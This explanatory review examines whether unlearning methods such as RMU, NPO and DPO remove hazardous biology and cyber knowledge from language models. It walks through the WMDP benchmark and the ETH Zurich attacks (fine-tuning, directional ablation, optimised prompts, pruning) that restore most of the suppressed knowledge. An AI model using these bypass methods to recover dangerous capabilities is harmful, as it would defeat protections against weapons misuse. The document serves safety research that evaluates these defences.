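# Recovering Hazardous Knowledge from Unlearned and Safety-Tuned Language Models

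## What unlearning promises and how it is measured

Machine unlearning means editing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first studied it for privacy, because European data-protection law lets people ask companies to delete their personal data, and a model may already have learned from that data. More recently they have used it for safety, editing language models (programs trained to predict text) so that they no longer answer questions useful to someone making a biological weapon or planning a cyberattack. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton tried to undo this editing. They reported that most of the missing knowledge came back after small interventions, such as brief further training on ten unrelated texts, which suggests that it had probably never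 been removed. This matters most for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public, because anyone can alter them.

### Three responses to hazardous text

A language model learns hazardous knowledge the same way it learns everything else. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of internet text. That text includes virology papers and write-ups of software flaws, and a model that predicts them well has stored some of their content. Łucki and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to remove all the dangerous material from a dataset that large. Much of that material is also ordinary science that isn't labeled as hazardous.

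Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline dangerous requests but does not remove the hazardous knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's underlying capabilities as intact after this training. The model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal, and to further training that erodes it.

Unlearning is supposed to protect against jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if the hazardous knowledge is gone. Their method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, and it became the usual target of later attacks. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set a demanding goal in which the edited system neither exhibits nor retains the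 unwanted knowledge and performs as well as before on everything unrelated.

Filtering happens earlier than either, with developers removing hazardous texts before pretraining so that the model never sees them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with several models trained from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts filtering among the best current ways to keep a model benign after other people modify it, but adds that nobody yet understands which kinds of capability filtering works for. The obvious drawback is that a developer who already has a trained model must start again. Unlearning is attractive largely because it avoids this.

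### Weights, activations and access

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it reads a particular text. In most language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The model turns the final state of that vector into probabilities for the next token. A wrong answer can therefore occur because the weights lack the information, or because they hold it but something else in the stream outweighs it.

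Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. Refusal training and most unlearning methods are kinds of fine-tuning, which gives some reason to suspect that they leave hazardous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a 2023 remark by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there.

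For unlearning, the developer prepares two collections of text. The forget set holds material the model should lose, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and the retain set holds material it should keep, such as general biology. Training then disrupts the model on the forget set while keeping it stable on the retain set. The forget set is only a sample of the subject and may not contain the documents the model learned from. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a forget set chosen for convenience can miss some of these documents.

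How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a chatbot on a company's website, while white-box access also lets them read and change the weights and activations. Some companies sell intermediate access, which lets customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, and point out that nobody can take such a release back. Releasing a model this way therefore gives everyone permanent white-box access to it.

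Li and colleagues proposed unlearning with black-box access in mind, and they stated that their method did not stop people from teaching an open model the material again. Łucki and colleagues attacked with white-box access. This is a harsh test of the use Li and colleagues described, but it is the right test of whether the weights still contain the knowledge, and the realistic one for open-weight models.

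### Two standards of success

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning as training meant to "actively suppress harmful capabilities" and, one sentence later, as a targeted way of removing them. Suppression and removal are commonly conflated in this way, and most of the dispute about unlearning is over whether it removes capabilities or only suppresses them.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difference between a model and a database. A developer can find and delete a row in a database, but nobody can isolate one document's effect on a model's weights, because training spreads that effect over numbers that also serve other purposes. The developer can instead delete the document from the training data and train a new model. Researchers often call this retraining the gold standard, and it suggests a behavioural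 standard for methods that need less compute: the edited model should respond as the retrained model would.

Removal asks for more. It means that the weights no longer carry the information, so that no method can get it out of them. A model may satisfy the behavioural standard while the knowledge is still in the weights and merely out of normal use, and that condition is suppression. (Formal definitions of exact unlearning compare the weights that the two procedures produce, which is stricter than comparing answers to any list of prompts.)

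Suppose a model is pretrained on pages containing a hundred facts about an invented town. A second model, retrained without those pages, can only guess, and gets about 25 of a hundred four-option questions about the town right. An engineer then edits the original model to add a large random vector to its residual stream whenever the town's name appears. The facts are still in the weights, but the noise keeps them from reaching the output, so the edited model also gets about 25 right. The two models look alike on ordinary questions. But if someone subtracts the noise, or trains the edited model on recipes for a few minutes until the effect fades, it answers nearly every question about the town correctly, while the retrained model still guesses after the same treatment.

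Lee and colleagues produced this situation on purpose. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the measured difference between their output probabilities approached zero. This is close to the best unlearning can do by the behavioural standard. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did.

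As a control, a third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself, so the head start came from something in the old weights rather than from the copying. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. These models are tiny, a whole language is a much broader target than a few facts about pathogens, and relearning speed is only indirect evidence of what the weights hold. Even so, it is hard to see how matching outputs could now be taken as proof of removal.

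The two standards also require different evidence. A large enough set of questions can test behaviour. Removal is a claim about every possible method of extraction, so failed attacks cannot prove it, but one successful attack refutes it. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as a failure if at least one method restores significant accuracy, provided that the method either leaves the weights unchanged or changes them using data with little or no relation to the unlearned knowledge. Without that condition, an attacker could teach the model the subject again, which would not show whether the original knowledge had survived unlearning.

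Removal would not make a model harmless either. Bogen and colleagues note that a retrained model can still generalise from its remaining training data to something close to what is missing, and that a user can put the missing information into the prompt.

The behavioural standard is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. Retraining a large model to serve as a reference costs too much, and someone would first have to decide which texts to leave out, such as whether to exclude a general virology textbook. Researchers mostly check instead whether the edited model scores close to guessing on a test.

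### The two benchmarks

Researchers nearly always test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier figure of 4,157, from a draft of the paper, still circulates. Unlearning experiments use the biology and cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of theirs because they doubted that the safety gain justified the harm to the model's general abilities.

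Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Evaluators take the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. Łucki and colleagues chose this scoring so that they could detect knowledge even in a model that would refuse to answer in writing.

The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies next to it. A public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues later tested two models on this private set, before and after unlearning, and found that accuracy was similar to that on the public questions. This is decent evidence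 that scores on the public set reflect more sensitive knowledge too, although multiple-choice scores have other weaknesses as a measure of knowledge.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a plan. They are more confident about low scores, writing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, but for a model that has just been trained to do badly on this subject, it assumes that the training removed the knowledge rather than only lowering the score.

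Damaging a model's general abilities can also lower its WMDP score to 25%, so researchers report its score on MMLU too, a broad multiple-choice exam covering 57 tasks. If the WMDP score falls sharply and the MMLU score holds, the edit was at least somewhat selective, but the MMLU average can hide losses in individual subjects. In tests of an early version of their method, Li and colleagues found that overall MMLU accuracy barely changed, while scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets, dropped steeply.

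### Gap recovered and its margin of error

Different methods push the WMDP score down by different amounts, which makes raw scores after an attack awkward to compare. A simple ratio helps:

gap recovered = (score after intervention − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 65% before unlearning and 30% after it, and an intervention raises the score to 58%. The intervention has regained 28 of the 35 lost points, so the gap recovered is 80%. The gap recovered is 0% if an intervention leaves the score unchanged and 100% if it restores the original score. It can slightly exceed 100% by chance.

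Luck affects scores because the number of questions is limited. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that traditional question-and-answer tests lack error bars, and recommends computing standard errors as for any other sample. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the invented model, which scores 30% on 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,273), or 1.3 percentage points. The standard error for a score of 65% is also 1.3 points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far, or about 2.6 points on either side of the score.

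The interval narrows somewhat for very high scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives intervals of roughly 2 points either way for four recent open models on the biology questions. Two of the models score 86.4% and 86.3%, which is too close to tell them apart, and a third is clearly behind at 78.1%.

A difference between two scores combines the errors of both. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The standard error is smaller when both models tend to miss the same questions. These errors carry over to the ratio. In the example above, the 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If unlearning had lowered the score by only 10 points instead of 35, the same errors in the scores would give the ratio a standard error of about 18 percentage points.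 Łucki and colleagues base their main results on the biology questions because unlearning lowers the cybersecurity score much less and the results there are more volatile.

None of these margins accounts for selection. A researcher who tries an attack in many settings and reports the best result will get a figure that is somewhat too high, even if every score is sound. Łucki and colleagues sometimes do this openly, for instance when they read answers out of each layer of a model and report the layer that did best. The best result is the relevant one for judging whether any route to the knowledge exists, but a lead of a point or two from such a search is weak evidence.

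## RMU: how the method works and what its authors claimed

Li and colleagues released WMDP in March 2024 along with an unlearning method named CUT, which steered a model's activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction. Further experiments showed that this direction contributed nothing and that CUT lowered WMDP scores by making the activations much larger. They replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same size, which worked just as well, and named the simpler version Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). They published the paper that summer at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

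The random direction that RMU uses is unrelated to virology or hacking, so the method doesn't find and erase particular hazardous facts.

### The two-part loss

A developer who applies RMU starts with two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The developer picks one fairly early layer, draws a random vector u of length 1, and keeps u fixed for the whole of training. Multiplying u by a large number c gives a target, c·u, far from where the model's activations normally lie. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

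loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

h(t) is the activation vector for token t at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the vector for the same token in the frozen original. The squared double bars denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two vectors. The forget loss is small when activations on hazardous text are close to the random target, and the retain loss is small when activations on other text are close to those of the frozen model. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

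Suppose activations had only two entries and the target were (30, 40). A token in a hazardous paper starts at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 29² + 38², or 2,285. A token in a retain text starts at zero distance from its activations in the frozen model, so at first only the forget loss changes the weights. But a change that moved every text toward the target would soon raise the retain loss by more than it lowered the forget loss. If α were 10, shifting the retain token by 20 units would add 10 × 20², or 4,000, to the total loss. The total loss is lowest when the change responds to features found in hazardous text and rare elsewhere. In effect, the model learns to detect those features and add a large fixed vector to its activations when they are present.

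Li and colleagues found it was enough to adjust the feed-forward parts of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. They think models encode knowledge in these feed-forward parts. All the other layers keep their original weights, along with any facts stored there.

The biology forget set consisted of research papers, including those the question writers had worked from, but not the questions themselves. The cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages about offensive hacking from GitHub. The team had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU did better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, apparently because training on similar texts made the model relearn the unwanted material. They therefore used general Wikipedia articles, so nothing in training specifically protected knowledge of harmless virology.

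### Why hazardous questions produce gibberish

Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations. This is probably partly because most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If the part that carries the text's meaning has length 5 and RMU adds an unrelated vector of length 50, rescaling leaves that part at about a tenth of its usual strength.

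The forget loss also pushes all tokens in hazardous texts toward the same vector at the chosen layer. If the loss reached zero, every token would have that vector, and later layers would receive no information about what the text said. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves a version of this for a forget loss applied to the model's final layer, where the statistical dependence between the activations and the next token cannot exceed a certain multiple of the loss. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that steering activations toward a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

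In practice the tokens' vectors become similar but not identical. Łucki and colleagues traced one hazardous question through an RMU model and compared the tokens' vectors at the last edited layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors differed from one another much as they did in the original model until the prompt reached a fragment of one technical term. The noise began abruptly there, and from that fragment to the end of the prompt, nearly all the vectors had similarities above 0.8 with one another.

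The switch responds to vocabulary regardless of intent. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled a word, and within a few lines produced only fragments. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly suspicious word in the answer adds noise that makes the next word worse. On subjects that do not set off the switch, the retain loss has kept the activations close to the originals, so the unchanged later layers process them much as before.

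### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation judged by GPT-4, fell only slightly. Three older methods did far worse on Zephyr. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by about 7 points and removed nearly all of the model's conversational ability. The comparison slightly favored RMU, since SCRUB and one of the other methods came from research on image classifiers, but RMU's lead was large.

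The paper describes the biology scores of Zephyr and Yi as near random. They are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 31.2% on 1,273 questions is about five standard errors above it, and Mixtral's 34.0% is higher still, so some of the knowledge still showed even by the behavioural standard.

RMU is less selective between closely related subjects. Zephyr's score on the WMDP chemistry questions, which the team had not tried to lower, stayed at 45.8%, and its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what random guessing would produce, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Yi's scores on the same two subjects fell by 35 and 38 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much in these subjects.

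They saw the same problem on harmless subjects. When they used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn law, its accuracy on law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and its accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they made it unlearn economics, accuracy fell by 33 points on economics questions but only 4 points on econometrics, which they wanted to keep.

### Probes and automated prompts

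Li and colleagues also tested whether the model retained the knowledge despite its low scores. At every layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to pick the correct option. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. The team concluded that RMU does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially".

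That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because a probe reads activations and the dispute is about weights. In the unedited Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could decode correct answers only from layer 19, well past the layers that RMU edits. If the later layers receive noise instead of a usable representation of the question, they never compute the answer and no probe can find it, even if the weights that would have produced it are intact.

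The second test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words when added to a prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt that the original Yi model refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 search steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor.

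The team tested only two prompts and calls the experiment qualitative. A larger problem is that GCG tries to make the model start with a cooperative phrase, which is the wrong goal against RMU. It works against refusal because the rest of the answer tends to follow. But when Łucki and colleagues gave an RMU model the opening of a correct answer, at various lengths, it still lapsed into nonsense because the noise from the question remained. They warn that noise-based unlearning can therefore look misleadingly strong against standard GCG. The result is decent evidence that RMU resists this particular attack, but it doesn't reliably show what the model still knows.

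Li and colleagues were less sure than their conclusion about the probes suggests. Directly after the GCG result, they write that because RMU edits only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model".

### The attacker the team had in mind

Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that keeps its weights private and serves the model through an interface. An attacker might send the model jailbreak prompts, or pay to fine-tune it through the interface, perhaps on hazardous text, and then ask it questions. To counter both attacks, the company applies unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning and before anyone can use the resulting model. The attacker can therefore influence the model before unlearning but cannot train it afterward. Vetted researchers could still have access to the original model, so that unlearning would not hinder defensive work.

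The paper also proposes removing hazardous knowledge from models before release, so that systems built on them do not keep it by accident. This use assumes that nobody is trying to get the knowledge back.

The defence against fine-tuning depends on the company applying RMU after a customer has trained the model on hazardous material. The company would have to repeat the unlearning for every customer's version. The plan is coherent, but neither robustness test followed this sequence, so the evidence for it is incomplete.

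Publishing the weights reverses the order, because an attacker can then train the model after the unlearning. Li and colleagues tested this too, applying an early version of the method to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuning it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Its performance on the cybersecurity questions returned, and they asked others to work on the problem. Because the forget set contains the material the model was supposed to lose, the experiment cannot show whether the model recovered that knowledge or learned it again from scratch.

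The team took the same position when others began to attack the method. After an informal experiment in 2024 partly undid RMU by altering the model's activations, one of the RMU researchers welcomed the broader tests in an online reply. The researcher explained that the paper had mostly considered fine-tuning through a company's interface, with unlearning applied afterwards, and so had examined only probing and GCG. A later comment from the team's side added that the paper had acknowledged the weakness to white-box attacks and included an experiment demonstrating it. Both points are fair. The team did not conceal the failure that later attacks exposed, although those attacks do count against its reading of the probe results.

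The same researcher was no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning, and wondered where unlearning ends and "robust refusal" begins. "Circuit breaking" seemed to them a better description. Other researchers had given that name to a broader method derived from RMU.

There is good reason to doubt that RMU counts as unlearning. Łucki and colleagues decline to classify a method called ECO as unlearning because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and instead uses a separate detector to spot hazardous prompts, then corrupts the input. RMU does change the weights, by training a detector and a source of noise into three of the model's own layers. But if the noise accounts for the whole drop in score, RMU differs from ECO mainly in where the detector sits. RMU would have a stronger claim to be called unlearning if much of the knowledge stayed lost after someone removed the noise.

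### Later uses of RMU

Despite RMU's limits, *Forget What Comes Next* still calls it one of the most widely used unlearning methods, and recent papers mostly treat it as the baseline to improve on. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU and on Adaptive RMU, a variant from Dang and colleagues that adjusts c to the size of the activations it displaces.

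RMU remains a respectable competitor on current models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model and then deletes those parts. With this method, scores on biology questions were 11.6 points lower than with RMU on Qwen3.5 and 7.8 points lower on Intern-S2, but RMU did better on Gemma 4. The new method also includes a light round of RMU to clean up what the deletion leaves behind.

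Other papers change one part of RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that random noise disturbs useful features as well as hazardous ones, and proposes a more selective disturbance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU is easy to reverse because it pushes activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and instead pushes only along directions in which they vary less. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one that represents truthfulness, and reports that the resulting models lose WMDP knowledge and answer more truthfully. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses RMU to make a model uncertain on demand, a purpose unrelated to safeguards.

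*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) takes its comparison figures for Zephyr from the 2024 paper. Its own method redirects activations while the model is running, without changing the weights. This lowers Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below RMU's 28.2%, and lowers MMLU by less than a point. A model can therefore match RMU's published cybersecurity result while its weights still hold everything they did before.

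## The ETH Zurich study: unlearning compared with refusal training

If RMU leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, it may protect a model no better than refusal training does. Łucki and colleagues tested this by attacking three versions of one model, each protected in a different way, with the same five methods. They presented early results at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and published the full paper in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

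### Three protected versions of one model

The team used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about 7 billion weights. They downloaded the public RMU version, so a poor reimplementation cannot explain the results. They trained the other two versions themselves. One used Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a general-purpose unlearning method whose effect on hazardous knowledge had not yet been studied. The other used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common technique for teaching models to refuse, and represented refusal training in the comparison.

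RMU trains on documents, but the team's NPO and DPO training needed questions with answers. The team had a GPT-4 model write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each of the WMDP text collections. For a hazardous question, the desired response was one of 80 stock refusals and the response to avoid was the correct option. These roles were reversed for questions from the retain set. The team also mixed in ordinary conversations to protect general ability.

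DPO training covered only the subjects that the model was supposed to unlearn, the same target as NPO. This is fair to both methods, but it makes the DPO model an unusual example of refusal training, which normally covers many kinds of harm at once. The training data also differed in format, with NPO and DPO using four-option questions like those in the benchmark and RMU using running text.

Early DPO models scored higher on the biology questions when the text format differed from the one used in training. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. One DPO model, trained only on text with these markers, scored 28.7% with the markers and 46.8% without them. Another, trained only on text without them, scored 45.9% without the markers and 61.7% with them, close to the original Zephyr's score. Changing the format cannot add knowledge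 of biology, so these models had kept knowledge that their training was meant to block. The team trained the final DPO and NPO models on a mixture of both formats.

The attacker in this study has white-box access and can also use the original model from before unlearning, or an equivalent made by fine-tuning the protection away. This is realistic for Zephyr because the original is public. A developer who released only an unlearned version would deny attackers the original, but most of the attacks don't need it. Only the search for optimised prompts relied on the original model, though directional ablation worked better with it in most cases.

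### How DPO and NPO work

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler way to train a model on human preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference. For each response, let r be the logarithm of its probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the reference. Then, in the form that the ETH Zurich study gives,

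DPO loss = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may differ from the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

If β = 1 and training raises the probability of a refusal from 1% to 4% while lowering that of a hazardous answer from 40% to 10%, the loss for this example drops from 0.69 to 0.06. The drop would be the same if the refusal rose from 1% to 16% and the answer stayed at 40%. The loss does not require the model to lose the answer, and DPO was not designed for that purpose. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim as selecting desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge. For instance, a model should know about a common misconception without asserting it.

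NPO grew out of an older unlearning method called gradient ascent. Normal training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. The trouble is that it never lets up. It pushes just as hard on an answer whose probability is already negligible, until the model produces gibberish on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. Their remedy was to take the DPO loss and drop the preferred response:

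NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer from the forget set, and p_ref is the probability in the reference. The push on each answer equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.2 once the answer's probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value, so training eases off on answers that the model has already stopped giving. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

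*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO, unlike DPO, does not require the developer to specify what the model should answer instead. NPO also rules out the easy solution in the example above, because making a refusal more likely does not reduce the loss unless the answer itself becomes less likely. This is some reason to expect a deeper edit, but a model can also make an answer less likely by blocking it in a late layer while the fact remains stored elsewhere.

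The original evidence for NPO came from a dataset of profiles of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, Zhang and colleagues could train a reference model that had never seen the profiles to be forgotten. When they unlearned a tenth of the profiles, NPO with an added retain loss was the only method that made the model's outputs statistically similar to the reference model's while largely preserving its general ability. This result meets the behavioural standard, but they left tests with adversarial prompts to future work.

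Łucki and colleagues found that plain NPO ruined the model's general ability when they applied it to a field as broad as hazardous biology. They therefore used the version with a retain loss, which rewards correct answers on the retain set. "NPO" below means that version.

### The failure test and the results

In the paper's failure test, an attack may change the weights only by using data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, a Wikipedia article about a football club reveals essentially nothing about pathogens. The paper doesn't specify how much accuracy must return to count as a failure, but the recoveries for RMU are large enough that this doesn't matter.

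The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap recovered in parentheses.

| Test | Intervention | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology | Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| WMDP biology | Fine-tuning, five forget-set samples | – | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| WMDP biology | Directional ablation | – | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
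| WMDP biology | Optimised prompt | – | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| WMDP biology | Pruning | – | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| MMLU | None | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MMLU | Fine-tuning, five forget-set samples | – | 58.0 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| MMLU | Directional ablation | – | 57.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| MMLU | Pruning | – | 56.5 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The fine-tuning figures here do not meet the paper's own test, because the five samples came from the forget set and could have taught the model something relevant. Separate runs that used ten samples from the retain set come closer to meeting it. In those runs, the RMU model scored 61.6%, the DPO model 57.0% and the NPO model 52.7%. Directional ablation deletes one direction from the activations at each layer, and the optimised prompt is a string of text placed before the question. Both methods leave the weights unchanged and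 clearly meet the test.

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying the final vector of the residual stream by a fixed matrix. These scores are called logits. *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist, showed that the same matrix often gives sensible results when applied to vectors from earlier layers. Early layers tend to yield nonsense, middle layers yield a fairly good guess, and later layers refine that guess. This technique, known as the logit lens, probably works because each layer adds to the stream instead of rewriting it, so the vectors keep roughly the same coordinate system across layers.

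Łucki and colleagues used it to look for answers that a model computes but does not output. After each of Zephyr's 32 layers, they compared the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the highest-scoring token as the model's answer at that layer. If a protection operates only near the output, correct answers should be visible in earlier layers.

The DPO model evidently computed many correct answers in its middle layers that later layers then overrode. Its final output was right 27.9% of the time, but its best intermediate layer was right 48.2% of the time (the figure in the paper's results table; the text gives 56%). The NPO model's best layer reached 38.6%. The RMU model's best layer reached 31.8%, less than 2 points above its ordinary score, and a gap that small could arise by chance from picking the best of 32 layers.

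The paper concludes that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than DPO does. That is correct, but only as a claim about activations. RMU's noise stops the model from computing an answer that the lens could detect, as it did with Li and colleagues' probes. Nostalgebraist had also cautioned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. In principle, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would show nothing.

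RMU therefore does best of the three on the logit lens, which only reads the activations, and worst on directional ablation, which edits them. The logit lens recovered almost nothing from the RMU model, but the same model scored 64.7% after directional ablation. A developer who relied on the logit lens would have ranked RMU as the safest.

### Pruning a small set of weights

Pruning means setting selected weights to zero, normally to make a model smaller. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama-2-chat, a family of open models from Meta, to find weights that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else.

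They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and dropping the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high on the refusals but not on the ordinary instructions. These weights, which they call the set difference, made up about 3% of the model. Setting them to zero raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90% and left its general ability largely intact.

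Łucki and colleagues adapted the procedure by computing one set of scores on the WMDP forget set and the other on MMLU. They removed 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Biology accuracy rose by 24 points for RMU, 11 for NPO and 22 for DPO, while MMLU scores changed by about 2 points at most.

The paper describes the method as removing weights that store hazardous knowledge, which should lower the model's score further. The score probably rose because the measure used to select weights ignores sign. It picks out any weight with a large influence on hazardous text, whether the weight helps the model predict that text or hinders it. In a protected model, many of the most influential weights are probably the ones that hinder it.

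Pruning is good evidence of suppression because setting a weight to zero does not write a fact into a model, so whatever the pruned model gets right must come from the weights that remain. Pruning still doesn't fit the failure test neatly. Łucki and colleagues state that only fine-tuning modifies the weights, but pruning does too, and it uses the forget set to choose which ones. In theory, that choice could add some information about the answers. A crude ranking of weights by influence seems very unlikely to add 24 points that way, especially since the rule does not search for deletions that improve the score.

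### Whether unlearning differs from refusal training

The paper's discussion begins with the claim that "existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training". The claim is based on four weaknesses that both methods share. They depend on particular directions in the activations and on a small set of weights, unrelated fine-tuning quickly undoes them, and an optimised prompt can bypass them across many questions.

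As a claim about mechanism, this is well supported for RMU. Its 101% recovery under directional ablation means that RMU removed almost none of the knowledge that the benchmark measures. But the results do not support the claim's suggestion that the protections are about equally strong. Four of the five methods recovered more from RMU than from DPO, and all five recovered less from NPO than from DPO.

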